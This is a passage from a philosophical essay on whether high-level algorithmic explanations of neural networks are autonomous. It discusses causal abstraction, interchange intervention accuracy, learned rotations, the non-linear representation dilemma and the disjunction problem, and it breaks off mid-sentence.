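List and Menzies apply this to experiments in which the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys' brains. From these recordings, a program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many firing patterns can realise the same intention to reach for a target. If the monkey would have made the same movement whichever of these patterns had occurred, List and Menzies call the relation between intention and movement realisation-insensitive. The intention is then a cause of the movement and the particular pattern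 is not, which they regard as support for the causal autonomy of the higher level. If the movement depended on the pattern, the intention would not exclude the pattern as a cause.

The test gives different answers for different inputs to circuit 2. Suppose the second pair is (0, 0) and we count all other values of the second pair as relevantly similar situations.

- If the first pair matches, the output is 1. B2 = 1 made the difference, because (1, 1) would also have given 1 and a mismatched pair would have given 0. The particular state for (0, 0) did not, because the state for (1, 1) would have done just as well.
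- If the first pair is mismatched, the output is 0. Now the state for (0, 0) made the difference, because every other second pair would have given 1. B2 = 1 did not, because it would have been the same for (1, 1), and the output would then have been 1.

So even if autonomy is all or nothing in each case, an explanation that covers many cases can have it in some and lack it in others. Someone who thinks autonomy comes in degrees could measure the degree by counting the cases in which the explanation is autonomous.

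But within a single case, the requirement is all-or-nothing. If the first pair is mismatched, B2 = 1 fails the test whether (1, 1) makes up half of the matching pairs or one in a million. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, show how easily realisation-insensitivity fails. Suppose one mental state causes another with probability 0.70 if one brain state realises it, and 0.69 if another does. Even this difference violates the requirement. Since brains are so complex, Gebharter and Eronen expect such differences to be very common. It would be surprising if they were rare in large neural networks.

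This example also shows that "approximately autonomous" can mean two things. Every realiser may make a small difference, as with 0.70 and 0.69, or most realisers may make no difference while a few make a large one, as in circuit 2. The average error could be the same in both cases, but only in the first would it always be safe to ignore the differences between realisers.

List and Menzies could reply that only relevantly similar situations count, and that a situation with a very rare realiser isn't one of them. They allow for various ways of specifying the similar situations. But then we have to decide how rare a realiser must be before we can leave it out, and a view based on degrees has to answer the same threshold question.

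### Are high-level explanations always poorer?

Franklin-Hall (2014) raises a more general difficulty for Woodward's approach in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. Woodward holds that an explanation is better if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Franklin-Hall argues that high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished" by this standard, because low-level explanations represent more of the features on which the outcome depends.

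We can explain why a car accelerated by saying that the driver pressed the pedal. A more detailed explanation describes the engine's parts and how they affect one another. With it, we can answer every question that we could answer with the simpler one, and we can also work out what would have happened if the connection between the pedal and the car's speed had broken down.

Franklin-Hall criticizes Woodward's account, not the special sciences. Many philosophers think high-level explanations are sometimes the best available, not merely the most convenient. Franklin-Hall calls a justification for this view a "Holy Grail" of the philosophy of science and argues that Woodward's account doesn't supply it.

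Woodward replies in part that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on its causes, and that it isn't enough for the outcome to be derivable in principle. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Likewise, nobody can explain the stock market in terms of particle physics, so we can't actually answer more questions about it with particle physics than with economics.

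This part of the reply doesn't help much with neural networks, because a computer can run the complete low-level model under any intervention. No human could follow all the arithmetic, but Woodward says a derivation can count as displayed even if humans can't follow it. So the low-level explanation of a network is available in practice and competes with the high-level one.

Woodward's other point carries over better. A microscopic description of a gas includes many details that the high-level description leaves out, but once we know the high-level facts, the gas's large-scale behaviour may not depend on any of them. When details are conditionally irrelevant in this way, we can use the high-level explanation but we don't have to, because leaving them out makes an explanation neither worse nor better. Woodward thinks, for example, that a full list of shades, with a note of which ones make the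 pigeon peck, captures the dependence of pecking on colour just as well as "red" does.

This answers Franklin-Hall only to the extent that the low-level details are irrelevant. In circuit 2, the high-level explanation of the output is no worse than the low-level one if B1 is 1, but it is clearly worse if B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. Woodward accepts such consequences. He holds that if the low-level details are not even approximately irrelevant, the high-level theory is inadequate, and an account of explanation should imply that it is.

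### What a measure can do

Defenders of high-level explanation have often relied on proportionality, the idea that a cause should contain just enough detail for its effect. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one, "red" explains the pecking better than "scarlet" because "scarlet" contains more detail than the explanation needs.

This has been hard to define. Franklin-Hall considers a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so the values match pecking and not pecking one to one, just as "red" and "not red" do. The variable therefore satisfies Woodward's original definition of proportionality. Woodward accepted the counterexample and now prefers explanations that represent the pattern of dependence more fully, which counts against a variable that leaves out every other colour.

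Franklin-Hall also worries about explanations that are too abstract, such as "the pigeon pecked because it saw something red, or someone tickled it, or someone offered it food". Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that explanations should identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. The list does this badly, while "red" specifies exactly what to change.

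Gebharter and Eronen replace these informal ideas with measures from information theory. The entropy of a variable, written H, is our uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. They define the specificity of a cause X for an effect E as the share of the uncertainty about E that disappears when we learn which value an intervention has given X:

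specificity = ( H(E) − H(E | X) ) / H(E)

H(E | X) is the average uncertainty about E once we know X. In circuit 2, let X be B1 and B2 together, and let E be the output. With equally likely inputs, the output is 1 on 10 of the 16 inputs, so H(E) is about 0.954 bits. B1 and B2 determine the output in three quarters of cases. In the remaining quarter, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(E | X) is 0.25 bits. The specificity is therefore (0.954 − 0.25) / 0.954, or about 0.74.

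The complete internal state has a specificity of 1, so low-level detail accounts for the missing 26%. If matching pairs were still half of the total but only 2% of them were (1, 1), the specificity of B1 and B2 would rise to about 0.96.

Specificity is much closer to a measure of autonomy than interchange intervention accuracy, which is higher for circuit 2 than for circuit 1 even though only circuit 2 has a grain error. In circuit 1, the internal states for B1 and B2 completely determine the output, so their specificity is 1 although the original circuit has the wrong rule for B2.

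Gebharter and Eronen also show that a high-level cause can never be more specific than its low-level realiser, because all the information it carries about the effect passes through the low-level state. So a high-level explanation can at best be as good as a low-level one, as Woodward says. The two are equally good exactly when low-level detail adds nothing to what we learn from the high-level variables. Proportionality does not settle which explanation is better, since a high-level cause can be more proportional than its realiser but less specific.

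They have another measure, conditional specificity, for how much low-level detail adds once we know the high-level facts. It is the share of the remaining uncertainty about the output that the low-level detail removes. This measure works badly for a deterministic network, because the complete low-level state removes all of that uncertainty. If the high-level facts leave any uncertainty, conditional specificity is 1, whether the deviant realiser turns up half the time or once in a million runs. If they leave none, the formula divides zero by zero. To measure degree usefully, we have to compare what the low-level detail adds with the original uncertainty about the output, as the 26% figure does.

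Nobody can list all the internal states of a large network, but researchers could estimate something similar by sampling. They would take one base input, swap in internal states from each of two random source inputs that agree on the high-level variable, and record how often the choice of source changes the output. For circuit 2, suppose the base input has a mismatched first pair and both sources have matching second pairs. The choice of source would then change the output in half of the trials if (1, 1) were as common as (0, 0), and in about 4% of trials if (1, 1) made up 2% of matching pairs.

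### Who decides how much is enough?

We can't tell from any of these measures whether a specificity of 0.96 is high enough to call an explanation autonomous. Robertson says it depends on our purposes. Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough to send astronauts to the moon, but not for GPS. "Smoking causes cancer" is precise enough for health policy, but may not be precise enough to guide a particular patient's treatment.

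A critic could object that this makes autonomy a matter of convenience after all. Woodward admits that scientists weigh advantages and disadvantages when deciding whether to include a small or rare factor, but points out that how small or rare it is depends on nature, not on the scientists. This seems right. Two researchers can agree that low-level detail supplies 4% of the information about an output but disagree about whether to call the explanation autonomous. Their disagreement does no harm as long as they report the percentage.

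The probabilities are a bigger problem, because Woodward's permission to concentrate on the most likely values is riskier for networks than for gases. Nature determines how often a gas gets into an unusual state, but people choose a language model's inputs, and some of them are trying to make it misbehave. An internal state that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations could occur every time for someone who knows how to produce it.

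Rare exceptions can also be the most important ones. Suppose that circuit 2 controls a door's lock, which opens if the output is 1, and that (1, 1) makes up 2% of matching pairs. According to the high-level explanation, the door stays locked if the first pair is mismatched and the second pair matches. This is right 98% of the time, which may be accurate enough for estimating how quickly the hinges will wear out. But someone worried about burglars cares most about the other 2%, when the lock opens.

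We could give harmful exceptions more weight in the measure, but then people would disagree about the number itself and not only about whether it is high enough. It seems better to specify exactly which outcome we are explaining. Woodward stresses that low-level detail can be irrelevant to one outcome and relevant to another. The answer to "Why does the door usually stay locked in these cases?" is almost completely autonomous, but the answer to "Why did it open last night?" is not, because it has to include the state for (1, 1). If we ask these questions separately, a high average can't hide a serious exception.

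### Explanations that mix levels

Woodward concedes that many high-level explanations are not fully autonomous, and expects some readers to find this disappointing. Facts about neurons plausibly make a difference to many psychological phenomena even when we already know the psychological facts. If so, an explanation that includes both kinds of fact is better than a purely psychological one, but adding facts about fundamental physics is unlikely to improve it. Woodward thinks this verdict is correct and that we shouldn't look for a theory of explanation that avoids it.

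A mixed-level explanation of circuit 2 is easy to write. C is same(B1, B2), unless B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. In that case, C is 0 if the internal state is the one for (0, 0), and 1 if it is the one for (1, 1). This explanation is exact, and if the inputs are equally likely, we have to look inside the circuit only a quarter of the time. In a mixed explanation of a large network, the fewer the situations in which we have to check activations, the more of the network's behavior the high-level algorithm explains on its own.

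Whether partial autonomy is enough depends on what defenders of autonomy wanted. It won't satisfy anyone who wanted what Loewer takes Fodor to have wanted, which is special-science laws that physics does not settle. It also falls short of Franklin-Hall's Holy Grail, because it never makes a high-level explanation better than a complete low-level one. But it can justify ignoring the low level most of the time.

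To use that permission safely, we need to know when it applies. With circuit 2, we can tell from B1 and B2 alone whether we need to look inside. With Sophie, even when we know that the target is red, we have to measure its wavelength each time to be sure that she will peck. Sophie's exceptions could be far rarer than circuit 2's, and the explanation of her behaviour would then have a higher degree of autonomy. But we can tell from the variables in circuit 2's high-level explanation when not to trust it, and no measure of degree captures that advantage.

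## Does a poor fit count only against the abstraction that was tested?

An experiment tests one abstraction at a time. A low interchange intervention accuracy shows that a particular algorithm often makes wrong predictions about a network, given one way of matching the algorithm's variables to the network's internal states and one set of interventions. The algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right and the researchers looked for its variables in the wrong place or included interventions it was never meant to cover.

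The claim that no high-level explanation of this network is autonomous is much bigger than the claim that one abstraction fits poorly. It means that no combination of algorithm, matching and interventions would work. A bad score rules out only the combination tested, so a defender can always propose another.

This reply defends only the possibility of high-level explanation. If a new model fits where the old one didn't, the new explanation may be autonomous, but the reply concedes that the old one still isn't.

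Narrowing the set of interventions is the easiest way to improve a fit, but also the least interesting, because the high-level model then doesn't cover the excluded cases. A real repair has to change the algorithm or the matching between its variables and parts of the network.

### Splitting a variable

Circuit 2 shows how changing the algorithm can work. Its grain error comes from counting (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the same value of B2, so the repair gives them separate values. The rule for C is then:

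| B1 | Second pair | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | different | 1 |
| 0 | both 0 | 0 |
| 0 | both 1 | 1 |
| 1 | different | 0 |
| 1 | both 0 | 1 |
| 1 | both 1 | 1 |

The old table had four rows and this one has six. The new model is right about all 16 inputs and all 256 interventions.

Circuit 2 has exactly three internal states for the second pair, so our model only gives them new names. That isn't true of models of larger circuits. Suppose each input can be any of ten shapes, and the fault occurs only when the second pair is two stars. Three values are still enough: "different" (90 pairs), "two stars" (1 pair) and "two of some other shape" (9 pairs). The model still leaves out most of the detail, and C's table still has six rows.

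If every matching pair behaved differently, the variable would need 11 values and C's table would need 22 rows. That is worse, but with a 100-row table for each pair, the whole model would still need only 222 rows, compared with 10,000 for a lookup table that lists the answer for every input.

We could keep splitting until we reached that lookup table, which for circuit 2 has 16 rows. The table is right about every ordinary run, and it has no internal variables for an intervention to test. But it doesn't explain how the circuit gets its answers, so "try another abstraction" needs a limit on how far the repairs can go.

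### Better matches for the same algorithm

Sometimes the algorithm is fine and only the matching needs to change. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. It has two internal units:

- h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
- h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

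The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The obvious matching makes h1 stand for the first input and h2 for the second. We can test this matching by running the network on the base input 0, 1 and replacing h1 with its value on the source input 1, 1, which is 0.60. The high-level model now has two 1s and predicts "true". But h2 is still 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

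This matching passes 30 of the 32 possible interchange interventions on single units. The other two fail because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the internal state back by 20 degrees before exchanging anything, its two coordinates are exactly x1 and x2, and all 32 interventions succeed. Someone who tested only the single units might conclude that the network only approximates the algorithm, and look for a low-level explanation of the two failures. Geiger and colleagues call the original negative result "spurious" because it depended on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

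Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search, the method that did best in the benchmark, learns one.

They tried this on a network that compares relations and has three hidden layers. It had learned the task perfectly, and it could not have memorised the objects because each one was a random list of numbers. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy at the first hidden layer, in per cent, for three algorithms that all solve the task. Guessing would score about 50%.

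| Separate variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Closest match to whole units | Search over groups of units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both relations | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| First relation only | 99 | 60 | 64 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 46 | 50 |

Without the rotation, the first row would look like evidence against the circuit. The rotation makes the fit perfect, although these scores come from the same interventions used to train it. The last row shows that the method didn't succeed with every algorithm. In the third hidden layer, even the rotated match for both relations fell to about 50%.

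An abstraction can fit perfectly and still not be the best description. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". A variable for whether the first word entails the second reached a 100% fit. But the part of the network that held this variable could be split almost perfectly into two smaller parts, one for each word. The researchers concluded that BERT had stored the two words there, not the relation between them.

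*Interpretability at Scale* (2023), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, also compared four candidate algorithms, this time on a larger model. It studied how Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, judged whether a price lay between two limits. The two algorithms that checked the price against one or both limits fitted well. The other two, which measured the distance from the midpoint or treated the pair of limits as a single item, fitted badly. If the researchers had tested only those two, Alpaca would have seemed to have no good high-level explanation.

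### Different algorithms for different inputs

A network may also use one method on some inputs and another on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 to add three numbers between 1 and 10. In the first four of its 12 layers, they could exchange each number separately. By layer 11, they could exchange only the complete sum. In the layers between, models in which GPT-2 had already added two of the numbers fitted partly, but none fitted well.

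They responded by combining models, assigning each input to one of several simple algorithms. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial model, which implies only that the network somehow has the answer. A combination's strength is the share of inputs assigned to the simple algorithms, and its faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy. A combination that left 250 of the 1,000 possible sums to the trivial model would have a strength of 75%.

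To build a combination, they tested each algorithm on every pair of inputs in both directions. For each algorithm, they looked for the largest set of inputs they could find on which its accuracy stayed at or above a chosen threshold. They kept the algorithm with the largest set, then repeated the process with the remaining inputs.

Strength trades off against faithfulness. In another experiment, GPT-2 evaluated logical formulas such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required perfect faithfulness, no single algorithm in the comparisons they describe covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they required only 80% faithfulness, every algorithm alone covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference. The results for addition followed the same pattern.

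This goes further than the BERT study's search for exchangeable inputs, which described only the inputs that one algorithm fitted and left the rest unexplained. But the method doesn't require the inputs in each group to have anything in common. If GPT-2 uses one algorithm when the first number is at most 3 and another when it is larger, that is a compact high-level fact. If the groups have no pattern, the combined model needs a lookup table to assign each input to its group. The researchers also chose the groups using the same interventions they used for scoring, so the percentages don't measure how well the groups would predict anything new.

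### Is a perfect fit always available?

The examples so far suggest that a defender should keep looking after a failure. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that makes this advice look empty. If we allow any reversible translation, however complicated, then under mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The fit is perfect for all interventions built from the values that actual inputs produce.

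The theorem has five assumptions:

- We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with all finite pieces of text.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never put a layer into the same state.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
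- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable but note that the second and third can fail. They also prove that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfies the second if its activations are exact real numbers.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that shows how a translation can create a fit. The circuit compares two pairs of inputs and has two internal variables. D1 is same(A1, A2), while D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2 and nothing uses D1, so the circuit never compares one relation with another in a separate step.

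Now we re-describe its internal state by keeping D1 under the name B1 and defining B2 as same(D1, D2). We can recover the old description because D2 equals same(B1, B2). The original two-step circuit fits the new description exactly.

To see why, take the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, which gives D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, and so B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. Replace B1 with 0, its value on the source input 0, 1, 0, 0. Translating back gives D1 = 0 and D2 = same(0, 0) = 1, so the output is 1, as the two-step circuit predicts. But we compared B1 with B2 when we translated back to D2, whereas according to the algorithm the circuit makes that comparison.

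The proof does this for any algorithm. Its translation gives each layer new coordinates, and every coordinate contains a code for the whole input. In an ordinary run on input 12, they all contain the code for 12. We can then decode the input from any coordinate and use it to calculate any variable of any algorithm.

An interchange intervention produces a mixture, such as the code for input 5 in one coordinate and the code for input 12 in the others. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can choose which network state it translates back to. We pick one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

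Llama answered every problem in the benchmark's addition test correctly. If the other assumptions also hold, some translation would raise the carry model's accuracy on those problems from 65% to 100%. Another would give 100% accuracy to an eccentric algorithm that subtracts the second number from the first and then adds the second number twice. A defender who may use any translation can always make an explanation fit, but the fit doesn't support that explanation, because the same method would vindicate every rival.

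The theorem makes a perfect fit easy to get only when the network and the algorithm already give the same output for every input. A translation re-describes only the internal states and leaves the inputs and outputs with their usual meanings. If the outputs differ on an ordinary input, no translation can remove the difference. The original circuit gets two of circuit 2's ordinary outputs wrong, so it can't fit circuit 2 perfectly under any translation.

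### What flexible translations find in practice

A proof that a translation exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained translations of two kinds. One kind used rotations and similar linear maps, and the other used small reversible neural networks, which are non-linear. They compared both with using no translation at all, and scored all three on interventions that they had not used in training.

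Their network answered more than 99% of inputs correctly on the task of comparing two relations. With linear translations, the accuracy for the relations fell sharply in the third layer, as in the earlier study. With non-linear translations, it was close to perfect in every layer, so it could no longer be used to tell where the network keeps the relations. The most flexible translations also scored over 80% on untrained networks that couldn't do the task.

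The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, for whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. Only the two largest learn the task in training, but non-linear translations gave a perfect fit for the untrained versions of all four. Untrained networks have random weights, so they had not learned to track who the giver was.

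However, the translation failed for one algorithm for the task of comparing relations, which stores the first object until the last step. The theorem implies that this algorithm should fit the trained network as well as any other. Yet its accuracy stayed around 50%, and was below 55% even on the 1,280,000 interventions used for training. When the researchers cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, accuracy on that set rose above 99%. The translation could memorise a short list of cases, but it was too small to represent the complicated mapping that the proof describes.

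Changing the names made a bigger difference. In the main experiment with Pythia, training and testing used different sentences, but the same names could appear in both. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that were not used in training, they could no longer find a match for the untrained version of the largest model. For the trained version, the non-linear translation still fitted perfectly and the linear one still fitted reasonably well.

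### Making the reply testable

Trying another abstraction is a meaningful test only if researchers say in advance what would count as failure. One way to do this is to limit the translations they allow. Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows what such limits can achieve. It used three pairs of objects, with P, Q and R standing for whether each pair matches. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer, so researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which one a network uses. The team trained one network to use the first formula's intermediate steps and another to use the second's, so they knew which formula each network used.

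Linear translations identified the correct algorithm in both networks. At the layer where the researchers had put the variables, the correct algorithm scored about 100%, while the incorrect one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear translations, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks. The test slightly favored linear methods, because the researchers had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own group of units, where a linear method can easily find it.

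A strict rule in favour of linear translations would also miss some real structure. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol in the direction of their activations and its position in the activations' size. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and admit that they know of no principled way to trade a translation's simplicity against its accuracy.

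Untrained networks can help with this choice. If a type of translation fits the algorithm to random weights, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues ran this check on distributed alignment search. The method failed on small untrained networks, and its scores rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input, which gave it much more random structure to search.

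Limiting the size of the algorithm also gives the reply some content. With ten shapes there are 10,000 possible inputs, so there are 2^10,000 ways to assign them yes-or-no answers. Suppose the model must, like the original circuit, have one two-valued variable for each pair and a rule for combining them. There are 2^100 possible rules for each of the two variables and 2^4 ways to combine them, so there are at most 2^204 such models. Almost every possible pattern of answers therefore has no exact model of this form. If a defender claims that a particular network has one, the claim could easily be false, so confirming it would be informative.

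The size limit has to cover the algorithm, the translation and any list of special cases. Otherwise a defender could keep the algorithm short by moving its complexity into the translation or the list. In the circuit that computes its answer directly, the algorithm looked simple because the translation performed the comparison, a step that a fair measure of size would count.

New inputs provide a further check, but they must differ from the old ones in a relevant way. The untrained networks that scored over 80% did so on inputs that weren't used to train the translation, because those inputs were random lists of numbers just like the old ones. The translation for the untrained Pythia model failed only when it was tested on new names. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child really uses the two-step algorithm, the algorithm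 should also work for a pair of arrows pointing up or down. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any translation, but hold that this explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new situations.

Testing on new inputs isn't enough either. In the experiment with the two formulas, non-linear translations fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly on new inputs. Researchers need to limit the translations they allow and also test on new kinds of input, because each step rules out some false matches that the other doesn't.

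### When failures add up

With limits in place, a failed search is evidence that no compact high-level explanation exists, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find one. Suppose we are 80% confident that a network has such an explanation, and that a search would find it 70% of the time if it existed. If the search fails, our confidence should fall to about 55%, and after a second, independent failure to about 26%. If each search had only a 10% chance of success, one failure would lower our confidence only to 78%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the rule that a poor fit counts only against the abstraction tested is nearly true of a single narrow test and quite wrong about a long series of good ones.

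However, testing the same algorithm in ten different ways is not such a series, because all ten tests fail if the algorithm is wrong. A failure also means little unless the method can find the right answer in a network where researchers already know it, as linear translations did with the two formulas.

Repeated failure to find an abstraction that fits could eventually suggest that a network is in the condition Goldenfeld and Kadanoff call "model chaos", where every microscopic detail matters. Such a network would have no compact high-level explanation, and the reply would be wrong about it.

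We could recognise model chaos by repeating the test for grain errors with finer and finer groupings of the network's internal states. In circuit 2, splitting one group in two removes every error, but in a chaotic network each split would remove only the errors of the few states it separated. The errors would disappear only when the model had become a list of states. If this happened under many groupings and several kinds of translation, it would be good evidence against every compact explanation, including those nobody had tried.

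No network discussed here comes close to that. Even in the Gemma-2 experiment, where most exchanges failed overall, most succeeded on a set of inputs that could be identified by a simple fact about position.

The search for a carry variable in Llama has been the most thorough, and several kinds of method have failed to find one. This is fairly strong evidence that Llama doesn't add by carrying, at least not in a form that anyone has thought to look for. It is much weaker evidence that Llama has no compact method of addition. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them using trigonometry. An algorithm of that kind need not contain a carry, so a poor score for the carry model doesn't count against it.

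## Can a simpler, less accurate model explain better than an exact one?

Repairing a high-level model until it fits the network may make it a worse explanation. Geiger and colleagues raise this problem with their imagined network that treats one mismatched pair as a match. Let M be the original circuit and M* the circuit amended to make the same mistake as the network. If the network strictly implements M*, why would anyone still explain it by M?

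Circuit 1 is a case of this kind, because it treats (0, 1) as a match. Here M* is the repaired model, which differs from M only in setting B2 to 1 for that pair. Both models are high-level, so we can't keep both by saying that they describe the circuit at different levels. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, point out that explanations at different levels usually complement each other, while explanations at the same level usually compete. Lightning and climate change can both explain a bushfire, but lightning and a discarded match are very unlikely to have both started it. M and M* give incompatible descriptions of what circuit 1 does with (0, 1), and M*'s description is correct.

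Geiger and colleagues mention several reasons why someone might prefer M anyway, without fully committing themselves to any of them.

### Saying that a network made a mistake

One reason is that a simpler model can let us explain an error as a misrepresentation. On the account Geiger and colleagues use, an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. According to M, B2 represents whether the second two objects match. When circuit 1 receives (0, 1), it enters the state that normally accompanies a match. We can then say that the circuit misrepresents the pair and that this is why it gives the wrong answer.

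We can't say this under M*. In M*, B2 is 1 if the objects match or if they are 0 and 1 in that order. The pair (0, 1) meets the second condition, so under M* the circuit has represented it correctly. We could reclassify any network's mistake as correct in this way, because an exact model always matches what the network does. Someone could still cause a misrepresentation by overriding B2, but none would occur in ordinary runs.

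Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Wentworth and Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, illustrate it with a brain state that occurs when someone sees either a picture of the actress Halle Berry or an impersonator of her. We want to say that the person mistook the impersonator for Berry. But if a state means whatever it correlates with, this one means "Halle Berry or an impersonator", and there was no mistake.

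Claims about representation also tolerate exceptions better than most scientific claims do. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, observes that my concept of an apple can still be about apples even if I sometimes apply it to wax fruit. But if an electron failed to attract a positive charge, physicists would count this against the theory that electrons are negatively charged, rather than say that the electron had made a mistake. So the exception at (0, 1) is less damaging to M if M is a claim about what the circuit represents rather than what it does.

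But the standard for what counts as an error may come from us. Wentworth and Petersen consider an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. We call this an error because we wanted the classifier to pick out cats. Similarly, a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next words in a text well. Circuit 1 would be working perfectly if somebody had built it to treat (0, 1) as a match.

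We can also call the circuit's answer wrong without using M to describe the circuit. It is enough to say that the circuit follows M*, that the task requires M, and that the two differ on (0, 1). This identifies the error and its source. It leaves out only the claim that the internal state is itself mistaken, which we need only if we want to explain the circuit by what it represents.

### Standards that come from training

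Someone who does want this needs a standard that doesn't depend on the person analysing the network. That standard could come from how the network was trained. A heart is supposed to pump blood, even if it fails, because pumping blood helped the animal's ancestors to survive. Making a thumping noise isn't its function, because the noise didn't help them survive. Wentworth and Petersen suggest that an internal state of a network could likewise represent whatever training optimised it to detect, even if it does so imperfectly.

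This would often favour M. If training penalised wrong answers, it favoured a state that tracks matching, and the exception at (0, 1) is a failure of optimisation. But if that pair never came up in training, nothing in the network's history distinguishes "match" from "match, or 0 and 1 in that order". Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, similarly identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead to a belief about X rather than one about "X or Y", which suggests that selection won't always decide between the two.

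On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state instead represents whatever it would probably come to indicate better if the system revised it in response to its own errors. Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, finds neither, and adjusts. Its concept is about ducks rather than "ducks or decoys" because these corrections make the animal less likely to apply it to decoys. Geiger and colleagues suggest that M could be an ideal of this kind, toward which error correction moves a network that currently computes M*.

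However, Buckner excludes systems that learn from labels supplied by someone else, because the labeller already knows the right answer and so does the work the theory is supposed to explain. This rules out most networks trained to compare relations. Language models that learn by predicting the next word come closer to meeting Buckner's requirement, since the text itself shows whether the prediction was right. But this correction pulls a network toward whatever people write, possibly including their common mistakes.

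We could test for such a pull by training the network further and checking whether its state for (0, 1) changes to the one for mismatched pairs. If it did, we would have some reason to call M the ideal. Even then, M would describe what the network was becoming, and M* would still explain its earlier answers.

A more radical view denies that there are any misrepresentations. According to *Conceptual Flux*, when we say we are correcting an error, we are giving up one concept and adopting another. On this view, further training would replace the network's old concept with the concept of matching, and M would describe the network only after that.

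### Is M simpler in a way that matters?

M uses one rule, "same", three times, while M* needs an exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a general practice of ascribing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. The idea is familiar from statistics, where a smooth curve that misses most of a set of noisy measurements often predicts new ones better than a wiggly curve that passes through them all.

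But circuit 1 isn't noisy. It gets (0, 1) wrong every time, so M* will predict its future answers better than M will.

M* can even be the shorter description overall, because M is simpler only if we leave out the network's wrong answers. Suppose there are ten possible shapes and the network treats one mismatched second pair as a match. There are 100 possible second pairs, so specifying which one the network gets wrong takes about 7 bits. The fault produces 100 wrong answers among the 10,000 inputs, one for each possible first pair. If we kept M, listing these inputs separately would take about 1,300 bits.

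M does better if we are interested in more than one network. Suppose we train many networks on this task and each ends up with a different faulty second pair. M correctly predicts each network's answers on 99% of inputs. An M* made for one network correctly predicts all of that network's answers but only 98% of any other's, because it includes the first network's fault and lacks the other's. So M better explains how networks of this kind do the task, although each M* better explains the network it was made for.

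The case for M may also be stronger for new kinds of input. Suppose we test circuit 1 on arrows, like the child in Geiger and colleagues' example. M predicts that it will succeed. The result depends on whether the circuit's fault lies in how it compares its inputs or in how it recognised the original objects, which earlier tests may not have distinguished. Geiger and colleagues note that some networks seem to begin by memorising answers and gradually replace them with a general method. An exception could be a leftover that further training would remove. This gives us reason to be optimistic about M and to test it on new inputs, but not to assume that it will work.

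### Forecasting a language model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran roughly this kind of test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used five tasks for which other researchers had already proposed high-level models, including the price task from the Alpaca study.

They then made ten changes that should make no difference, such as replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign, adding typos or rephrasing the question. Llama's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points. They wanted to predict, without knowing the correct answers, which of Llama's answers would be wrong.

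They compared several methods, including these:

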